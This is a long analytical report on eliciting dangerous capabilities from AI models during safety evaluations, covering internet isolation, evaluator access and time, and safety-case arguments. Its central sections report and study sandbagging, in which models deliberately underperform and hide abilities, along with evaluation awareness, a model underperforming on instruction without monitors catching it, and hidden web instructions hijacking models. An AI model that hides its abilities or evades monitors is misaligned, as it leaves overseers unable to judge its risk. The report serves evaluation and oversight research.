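These events result partly from good elicitation. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers remove its refusals, give it security tools, tell it to keep trying and allow it millions of tokens. These changes make the test more informative, but they also make a mistake in the network settings more dangerous. A weak model that escapes the test environment will probably do little, whereas the models that most need thorough testing can do real damage if they escape.

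The safest response is to cut the internet connection, but then the model has fewer resources than an outside attacker would give it. The model can't download a missing tool, read the manual for an unfamiliar program or look up a recently published flaw. Turtayev and colleagues left out some puzzles for this reason. A failure caused by isolation is spurious in METR's sense, because an attacker could fix it by connecting the model to the internet.

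Several arrangements lie between the two extremes. Testers can copy manuals, software packages and vulnerability databases into the isolated network, and build imitation websites and companies for the model to interact with. They could also give the model one tool that reads the web and another that attacks only simulated machines. OpenAI has used a similar separation as a safeguard in its products. When ChatGPT agent was released, its command line could download only images and certain datasets, and OpenAI's deep research model ran code in an environment with no internet connection.

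Live web pages pose some risk even to a model that can only read them, because a page can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Before OpenAI added protections to its deep research model, such attacks succeeded in about 2% to 4% of text tests and 5% to 19% of tests with images. Afterwards, nearly all failed. In an evaluation, a successful attack could spoil the result or leak confidential test material.

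The effect of isolating a model from the live internet therefore depends on the danger being tested. Most biology and chemistry tests need only reading, so a model that has filtered search and is tested on unpublished questions loses little that a real user would have. Cyber tests lose more, although an extensive offline collection of the relevant software and documentation can replace much of what is missing. The loss is probably greatest for tests of autonomous operation, where the task may be to open accounts, earn money or rent computers. A simulated internet may make these tasks easier or harder than they would be on the real one.

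Testers could estimate how much isolation lowers a model's score by running harmless tasks with and without a live internet connection. Suppose a model completes 50% of a set of ordinary programming tasks in isolation and 58% with a live connection. The tester could take eight points as a reasonable first guess at the effect of isolation and add them to the safety margin on the dangerous tasks. The guess could easily be too low, because the harmless tasks may depend less on the internet than an attack would, but using it would still be better than assuming an attacker would get the isolated score.

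## Whether elicitation recovers abilities that a model withholds

Internet access, better scaffolds, larger token budgets and repeated attempts raise a model's score only if the model uses them to try to pass the test. If the model is deliberately doing badly, a tester can provide all of these, still get a low score, and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

### Refusal, low effort, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

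Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If it refuses half of them regardless of difficulty, it scores about 30. The refusals usually show up in the transcripts, and a helpful-only version of the model should recover most of the lost points. If the model instead guesses whenever a question needs several steps of reasoning, it might score 45. Short attempts and skipped steps in the transcripts would suggest low effort, which a better prompt might correct.

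Sandbagging is harder to spot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities. A model capable of scoring 60 could get almost any lower score by giving plausible wrong answers. A score of 5 would give it away, because guessing earns about 25 and the model would have to recognise the right answers to score so far below that. But a score of 40 would look like ordinary weakness.

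Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model can't underperform only on tests unless it can tell them apart from real use. However, noticing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's score, and may lead it to try harder.

A model can sandbag without having plans of its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for instance with training that is meant to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. A developer could also do it on purpose, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators. Milder cases occur naturally. Researchers found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

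### Testing the methods on locked models

Testers can't tell whether an elicitation method works if they don't know the model's true ability. Researchers therefore build models that hide a known ability, then try to recover it without using what they know about how it was hidden.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the setup that most later work uses. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The recovered share of the hidden ability is (*E* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), where *L* is the score while the ability is locked, *U* is the score with the password, and *E* is the score after elicitation without the password. A model that scores 30% locked, 70% with the password and 62% after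 elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The researchers tried to unlock models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others.

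The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weak model, the score stayed below the password score no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because there may be no person or older model that can supply good examples of the abilities that worry testers most.

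Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, often recovered most of the ability too. It did poorly on mathematics, where the locked model seldom found a right answer to reinforce. More recently, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Exploration Hacking* whether reinforcement learning always recovers an ability when a model resists the training, although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered it in their experiments.

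### Prompting, fine-tuning and direct edits

Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried to make their models resist clever prompts, so their study can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared the two on models with stronger locks. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that both methods could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions in that comparison, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. A third method failed. This was activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

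Le and colleagues dispute the result on steering. They record the model's internal activations, a long list of numbers *h*, when it is answering honestly and when it is withholding. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, scaled to length one. They then replace the model's position along that direction with its honest value *t*:

*h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*

In one small model, the locked state sat at −28 along this direction and the honest state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the model about 61% of the way from the locked state to the honest one, to around +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moved the model only 29% of the way and recovered about a quarter of the hidden ability. Earlier attempts at steering may have failed because they stopped short of this threshold.

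Across eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It did nearly as well on two of the models Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but recovered only 44% on a third. Adding random noise, another proposed way of exposing hidden abilities, failed on all eleven. The edit failed against one kind of lock, circuit-breaking.

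*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone who can edit a model's internals has access to its weights, and fine-tuning already works in that setting. The edit could still help where nobody can write correct answers to train on, because it doesn't need them. But it does need a few recordings of the model being honest, and a tester who suspects a new model of sandbagging may not know when it is honest. Fine-tuning on correct examples remains the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

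### A blind test with five models

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were withholding abilities. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test in which one team prepared five models and a second team had to identify which ones withheld abilities. A model called Cedar did so on many tasks, and one called Oak did so only on security puzzles from InterCode. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits such as switching languages mid-answer.

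The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. It flagged all three benign models and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign. The probes had pointed to Cedar as deceptive, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

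The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one benign model but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it got two out of five right. After the game, the researchers ran some of the experiments the team had missed.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Models or tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompts and worked examples | Smaller gains than some benign models | 8 points on the security puzzles | Some gains as large as the sandbaggers' |
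| Training to stop refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Training on one correct solution to a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost none | 10 points in one case |
| Training on one correct solution to the same task | Full recovery | About 35 points (after the game) | 10 points in two cases; far more at tic-tac-toe |
| Random noise in the weights (after the game) | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Slightly smaller gains |

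The result for refusals means that a helpful-only model may still sandbag, which is important for current practice. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, but they used data much closer to the test.

Oak also shows a weakness in training on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. If a model withholds its abilities only on the dangerous task, it has no withheld ability on the stand-in for training to recover. Cedar improved broadly because it was withholding its abilities on almost every task.

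Even the best method had trouble distinguishing sandbagging models from benign ones. Its 35-point gain on Oak was nearly three times the 13 points that Oak was hiding, so it must have done more than recover the hidden ability. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which would tend to inflate the scores of benign models as well as sandbaggers.

This confusion is less harmful than it sounds for a decision about safeguards. If one example raises a benign model's score by 10 points, the first score was too low and the developer should use the higher one, provided the model hasn't just memorised the solution, as it could at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for proof that it exists. Proof would still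 be valuable, because deliberate deception in one evaluation would cast doubt on the model's results in all the others.

The game's results may not generalize, because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, only one team searched for them, and the tasks had clear right answers. Training on an example is harder for open-ended research, where nobody may have a good answer to train on. It can also disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think. The team failed to catch Oak partly because it didn't have time to train any model on the security puzzles.

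### From locked models to natural ones

If a method recovers the hidden ability in 18 of 20 locked models, the observed recovery rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. In the blind test, training on the same task eventually unlocked both sandbaggers, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 16%.

These intervals apply to other models locked in the same way. They apply to a model that withholds an ability without having been locked only if natural withholding resembles the artificial kind. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and that the method would otherwise work 20% of the time. The expected recovery rate is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. Testing another 200 locked models would narrow the interval around the 90% but would not improve the guesses of 50% and 20%, which matter at least as much.

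Natural withholding may be harder to undo than a deliberately trained lock. A locked model follows a simple rule, and its makers have usually trained it to be good at the hidden task shortly before locking it, which may make the ability easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model with goals of its own might also perform well whenever it recognised training and continue sandbagging elsewhere.

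Withheld abilities could, in one respect, be easier to recover from a natural sandbagger than from a locked model. A locked model has its instructions built in, but a natural sandbagger may have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and it may do so in written reasoning that testers can read.

An edit using a direction that Le and colleagues found on school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about weapons. But the edit did not carry over between models that withheld for different reasons. The direction from a model prompted to do badly was nearly unrelated to the one from a model trained to do badly. If two artificial kinds of withholding differ this much, withholding that arises naturally could easily differ from both, which is a reason for caution.

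### What developers and outside evaluators report

Recent reports cover evaluation awareness much more than sandbagging. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, saw such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum. GPT-5.5 showed it in 27.7% of runs at extra-high effort.

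Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. Test awareness may also be rising in Anthropic's models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being in a test more often than its recent predecessors did, although one set of the company's data suggested the opposite.

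These figures come from tests of behavior, where a model that knows it is being tested might act better than it would in real use. On a test of dangerous ability, the worry is that it would perform worse, and the figures don't show whether that happens. They also count only the awareness that a model writes down. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and to leave out more of what a monitor would need, so a low count might mean that it noticed the test but didn't write that down.

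OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on evaluations, could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. OpenAI did not present this as evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts that this will stay true, and expects it to fail just when the danger is greatest. If a check of 1,000 transcripts found no cases, the rate of sandbagging that the grader could recognise would probably be below 0.3%, but the check would not measure sandbagging that the grader couldn't recognise.

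### When a search finds nothing

There are occasional reports of models underperforming without being told to, but little public evidence that any model has deliberately hidden a dangerous ability from its testers. This may be because current models rarely do it. A model would need to recognise the test, have a reason to fail it and fail convincingly. Today's low scores also have many mundane explanations, such as a broken tool or a small token budget. A tester who blames every disappointing result on sandbagging will wrongly suspect benign models, as one team did with three.

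Successful sandbagging would also leave this record. Finding no sandbagging is more reassuring when the search was likely to catch it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is sandbagging, and its checks never raise false alarms. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2% if the checks would catch 80% of sandbagging models, but only to about 9% if they would catch 10%.

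Developers could estimate how often their evaluators catch sandbagging by hiding locked models among the models they test. Few developers seem to publish such an estimate, and the one blind test described here suggests that evaluators relying on transcripts and prompts alone would do badly. The estimate would also be uncertain because locked models may not resemble models that sandbag naturally. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the dangerous task avoids some of this difficulty because it can raise the score even if nobody knows why it was low. However, it requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and someone who can produce the examples.

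## Whether evaluators have the time, access and skill of outside actors

Evaluators from outside a company rarely get a model's weights, and they usually have only days or weeks to test it before release. The people who later misuse the model have no such deadline. To match those people, or to leave a margin for what they will discover, a tester has to know what advantages they have.

### A few testers and many users

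| | Evaluators before release | Outside actors after release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days to a few weeks | Months or years |
| People | A small team | Anyone who can use the model, with widely varied expertise |
| Version of the model | Sometimes a helpful-only version with its reasoning visible | The product with its safeguards, or the weights if someone has published or stolen them |
| Information | Whatever the developer shares | Public documentation and other users' discoveries |
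| Tools | Those that exist at the time | Those that exist at the time and any that appear later |
| Computing budget | Often large | Small for most, large for a few |

In a hypothetical example, a certain combination of prompt and tools would double a model's score. Each of six evaluators has a 5% chance of finding it, and each of 5,000 users has a 0.1% chance. If everyone searches independently, the chance that at least one evaluator finds it is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), and the chance that at least one user does is more than 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Real users copy one another and try many of the same things, so their chance would be lower, but only one of them has to succeed and publish the result.

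Better access can make up for having fewer people. If a released model refuses a dangerous task, evaluators with a helpful-only version don't have to get around its safeguards, which many users would never manage to do. This advantage is much smaller for a model like Kimi K3, which hardly refused offensive tasks. A helpful-only version also doesn't help evaluators find a better scaffold, which was the problem in one of the best-known short evaluations.

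### Ten days with o1

In 2024, METR had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. A few days' work on the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities.

METR classed about 70% of the failures as spurious. One of its researchers later explained that METR used the term broadly, and that a small amount of work had fixed about half of such failures in earlier models. If a model failed 60 runs out of 100, those figures would imply 42 spurious failures, 21 of them quick to fix. Fixing those 21 could raise the score from 40% to as much as 61%. Ten days was too short for METR to find out how much the score would actually rise.

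METR also described its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year as preliminary. It later tested the full o1 on an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. The American and British government institutes also tested a pre-release version of o1, and they call their findings a preliminary and partial assessment (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The British institute's access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been even shallower. The commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* points out that Anthropic's model card described the company's techniques for avoiding refusals as internal, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This is an inference from what the model card left out, and Anthropic may have shared more than it reported.

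### Twenty business days and three levels of access

The EU Code sets a standard that these evaluations would not have met. Its Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Testers should also have an adequate computing budget and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 generally requires companies to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams.

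The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
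| AL1 | Queries and answers, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, and a switch for the safety classifiers | System prompt, available tools, an outline of the training topics, and brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, control over sampling, and the probability of each output token | Tool settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
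| AL3 | The model's internal activations, and training towards any goal the evaluators choose | Breakdown of the training data, design of the scaffold, and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters a great deal for elicitation. Fine-tuning on correct examples is the most reliable known way to recover an ability that a model withholds, and evaluators at AL1 can't do it. Token probabilities also save time. If a model has a 5% chance of choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question, evaluators who can see the probabilities learn this from a single query. If they could see only the answers, they could ask 100 times and their estimate would still be uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

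More of one kind of access doesn't fully replace another. Evaluators with a week probably can't read the documents that came with a model or build experiments that use its activations. Charnock and colleagues still think richer information or token probabilities could partly make up for a short test.

They consider AL2 within reach for the leading companies today. OpenAI has previously provided parts of it by letting outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data and see token probabilities. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full access to a closed model, and of no company that had allowed more than 20 business days. They relied on public reports, so companies may have given more privately. The levels also reflect one reading of the Code, and a regulator might read it differently.

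### What evaluators have received

METR got GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, which is about the Code's minimum of 20 business days. It had three weeks with o3 earlier that year, according to The Decoder. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds on o3 and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

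The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* divides the institute's testing into three tiers. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days to run and one to two weeks to check and report. The middle tier adds elicitation tailored to the model and some work by experts, and takes one to two weeks. Only the third, which can last several weeks, allows full expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people. An evaluator with less than a week can therefore run automated tests but may not have time to check them properly. The institute said its own methods had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

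The depth of evaluators' access has improved more clearly than the time they get. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The guide matters because a developer's own settings can greatly change a score, as they did for this model on ARC-AGI-3. METR still couldn't robustly estimate what the model could do because of cheating and a shortage of long tasks, which better access would not have fixed.

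Evaluators have also begun to see models earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at each release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

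That argument led to a new arrangement in autumn 2026, in which evaluators work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

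Four months is far longer than any of the earlier tests, but the assignments at OpenAI have little to do with eliciting dangerous capabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them as covering alignment, monitoring and safeguards, such as whether a model would covertly work against its developer and whether anyone would notice. Unless evaluators also have months to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the model, attackers who want to misuse it in biology or cyberattacks will have about as large a time advantage as before.

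### What outsiders find after release

Users got more from o1-preview than its evaluators had. After the model's release, scaffolds such as AIDE substantially improved its coding, according to the METR researcher who had commented on the spurious failures. METR had declined to give an upper bound on the model's capabilities because it expected improvements of this kind.

Palisade Research deliberately sought such outside efforts. Its *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025) describes two security competitions that Palisade opened to teams entering AI agents. One drew about 400 teams and the other about 8,000, most of them human. The best AI entrants ranked in the top 5% of the first and the top 10% of the second. The prize money totaled $7,500, and Palisade proposes such prizes as a cheap and quick addition to in-house elicitation.

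The results show that outsiders will do competent elicitation for very little money. They are weaker evidence that a crowd does better than an in-house team, because a ranking against human competitors doesn't show how a good internal team would have done with the same models and hours. A fair comparison would give both groups the same model and the same unseen puzzles, then compare their best scores and spending. Public contests also provide limited evidence about danger, because participants use released models with their safeguards on, nobody could responsibly hold an open competition in weapons biology, and people who have found a valuable criminal use for a model have no reason to enter.

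Evaluators can also keep working after a release, which would reduce the outsiders' advantage in time. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a product gains a tool such as web search, a company opens a fine-tuning service, or outsiders publish a new agent framework. The Code also provides for outside monitoring after a model reaches the market, with access to the least-safeguarded versions and their reasoning. Retesting would have found the improvement in o1-preview, but only after users had it.

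### A skilled person working with the model

Most automated tests give a model a task and no further input. A professional using a model divides the job into parts, notices wrong answers, asks again and supplies what the model lacks.

Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. On its own, it completes the whole job with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If an expert catches and corrects three out of four errors, the error rate for each step falls from 20% to 5%, and together they succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A scaffold that retries failed steps would produce some of this improvement where a computer can check the work, but in laboratory biology a computer often can't.

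A test of the model alone would put this capability at 11%, which is misleading if the threat actor is a professional. But the 60% needs a baseline too, because the expert might have succeeded half the time without help. For beginners, testing the model alone can overstate the capability. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial benefited much less from the models than the models' written test scores would suggest.

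The UK institute uses experts in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they test whether the model can help with particular steps the institute has defined in advance. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get. Goal-based probing may uncover a route that no test designer had thought of. Experts can also explain why an answer would fail in practice, as the biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent did.

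The drawback is cost, which limits the range of subjects and the number of repetitions. The institute usually tests each scenario only once. If an expert and a model would succeed in 30% of sessions, a single session has a 70% chance of missing the capability. Experts also differ in how well they use models, so a specialist who has never worked with an AI agent may get less from one than a less qualified person who uses them every day.

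Expert sessions and automated tests therefore work best together. Experts can record what they did to rescue a failing attempt, and testers can build the steps that worked into a scaffold and run it hundreds of times. For scenarios with an inexperienced actor, the institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with real beginners instead.

### What companies disclose

People without special access depend on what companies publish. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025, only three of eight companies described their elicitation methods.

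The three that reported something differed in what they covered:

- Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and rewrote prompts after analysing failures. In cyber tests it allowed flexible token limits and had the scaffold summarise long attempts.
- OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at security challenges.
- Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. For machine-learning research, it reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so they are two ways of dividing nearly the same amount of time.

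None of these descriptions would let an outsider judge whether the evaluators' effort matched a particular attacker's. A reader could compare twelve attempts with the number an attacker might make, but "prompt engineering" could mean an afternoon of work or several months.

Some of the companies have since opened up to evaluators. Meta, which reported nothing in 2025, gave METR its most capable internal model in early 2026, and METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. This access lets one organisation examine a model, but the public still can't tell how the companies elicited the scores in their own reports. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives precise rates of evaluation awareness. Readers can use these to interpret its behavioural tests, but can learn little from them about how hard anyone tried to raise its capability scores.

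### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' most serious reason for limiting evaluators' access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it or lose control of it. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and people who test several companies' models may carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can let evaluators fine-tune and examine a model through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. They also recommend temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, which other industries already use for inspections. These measures address most of the worry about stolen weights but do less to stop evaluators from passing on what they remember, so companies also rely on non-disclosure agreements.

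Giving evaluators access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to reduce the burden. Starting tests earlier, on versions from partway through training, would help reduce the delay. The model would still change, so evaluators would need to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

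Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors if published. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. A detailed account of successful elicitation could serve as instructions for an attacker, which justifies withholding the working prompt or scaffold. That risk hardly applies to the number of attempts, the token budget or the days of access.

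Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic now has three tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute.

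METR's agreements in 2026 show how much such terms can differ. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR needed approval only for the private information it included, but any company could have left the project without public notice. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations affected some of its judgements. For instance, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant to the risk.

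OpenAI's November programme drew sharper criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of a safety research group as objecting that nobody had access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI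 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

Money also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it uses access and tokens that the companies provide. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. An evaluator who hopes for further contracts has a reason to stop elicitation while the scores are still comfortably low, and could defend stopping at many different points.

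## How to build the argument that elicitation was thorough

Outsiders can judge a decision to stop testing more easily if the testers wrote down why they stopped and what would show that they stopped too soon. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this in a safety case. They claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, break that claim into smaller ones, and give evidence for each. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the first formal safety cases appeared in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep them up to date from the start of a system's development until it goes out of use.

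AI developers have mostly relied on an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer claims that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this by showing that the model stays below a set of capability limits. A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. An inability argument depends more on elicitation than either of these does, because it gives no other reason to expect safety if the testers miss a capability.

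### The template for a cyber inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through such an argument for cyberattacks. It runs from the overall claim down to individual test results:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model doesn't enable any of the attacks that the developer has identified as plausible. Each combines a threat actor, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
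3. The model performs below a set threshold on tasks that stand in for the attack, such as capture-the-flag puzzles.
4. The model scored below that threshold in each test set-up, for example when working alone and when helping a person.

Each step down needs its own supporting claim. The developer can replace a real attack with a set of puzzles only if success on the puzzles is a good guide to success in the attack. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

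The last step of the argument depends on elicitation, because a low score is evidence of inability only if the testers elicited the model's abilities as fully as the scenario requires. Goemans and colleagues divide this requirement into the claims that the testers made enough effort and that the model wasn't sandbagging. To support the first claim, testers should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. They should also follow public leaderboards to learn what works for others, and have outsiders review their records. This claim has two defeaters: attackers may keep their improvements secret, and a government may have better training data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold to guard against both.

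Two of their recommendations are hard to combine. They recommend testing at least the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They also accept limited elicitation where the threat actor is unsophisticated. But if testers use light elicitation because the actor is a beginner, and the model fails, they learn little about a professional who would get more out of the same model. The inference from easy attacks to harder ones holds only if testers elicit as hard as the strongest actor they want the result to cover.

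Goemans and colleagues' treatment of sandbagging is out of date. In 2024, they thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive testers by deliberately underperforming. Two years later, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when told to, and that its monitors could fail to detect it.

The top claim is also vague. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a numerical threshold, testers can't use the top claim to work out how sure they need to be of the claims at the bottom of the argument.

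### A worked case: Heron and the Tallow group

Larkfield, a fictional developer, wants to sell access to its model Heron without publishing the weights. The threat actor is the Tallow group, three criminals who can program but have no security training. They have €20,000 to spend on tokens and six months to work, and they can download and run a public scaffold. They want to break into one particular mid-sized company, whose defenders would notice repeated attempts.

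Larkfield claims that Heron can't make the group as effective as cybersecurity apprentices. Apprentices with a search engine solved 40% of Larkfield's test tasks, so the threshold is 40%. Heron, working alone with one attempt at each task, solved 12 of 50, or 24%. Six claims must be true for that result to support Larkfield's conclusion.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it | Usual weak substitute |
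|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks stand for the harm | People who do better on the tasks also do better in realistic simulated break-ins | Non-experts with Heron succeed in a simulated break-in although Heron fails the tasks | The tasks come from a popular benchmark |
| The tools match the group's | A list of what the group could buy or download, and transcripts in which each tool works | A run that failed for want of a common tool | A note that the model had "tools" |
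| The scaffold is competitive | Heron does about as well in it as in the best public scaffold and in Larkfield's own product | Another scaffold solves several more tasks on the same budget | The scaffold worked for the previous model |
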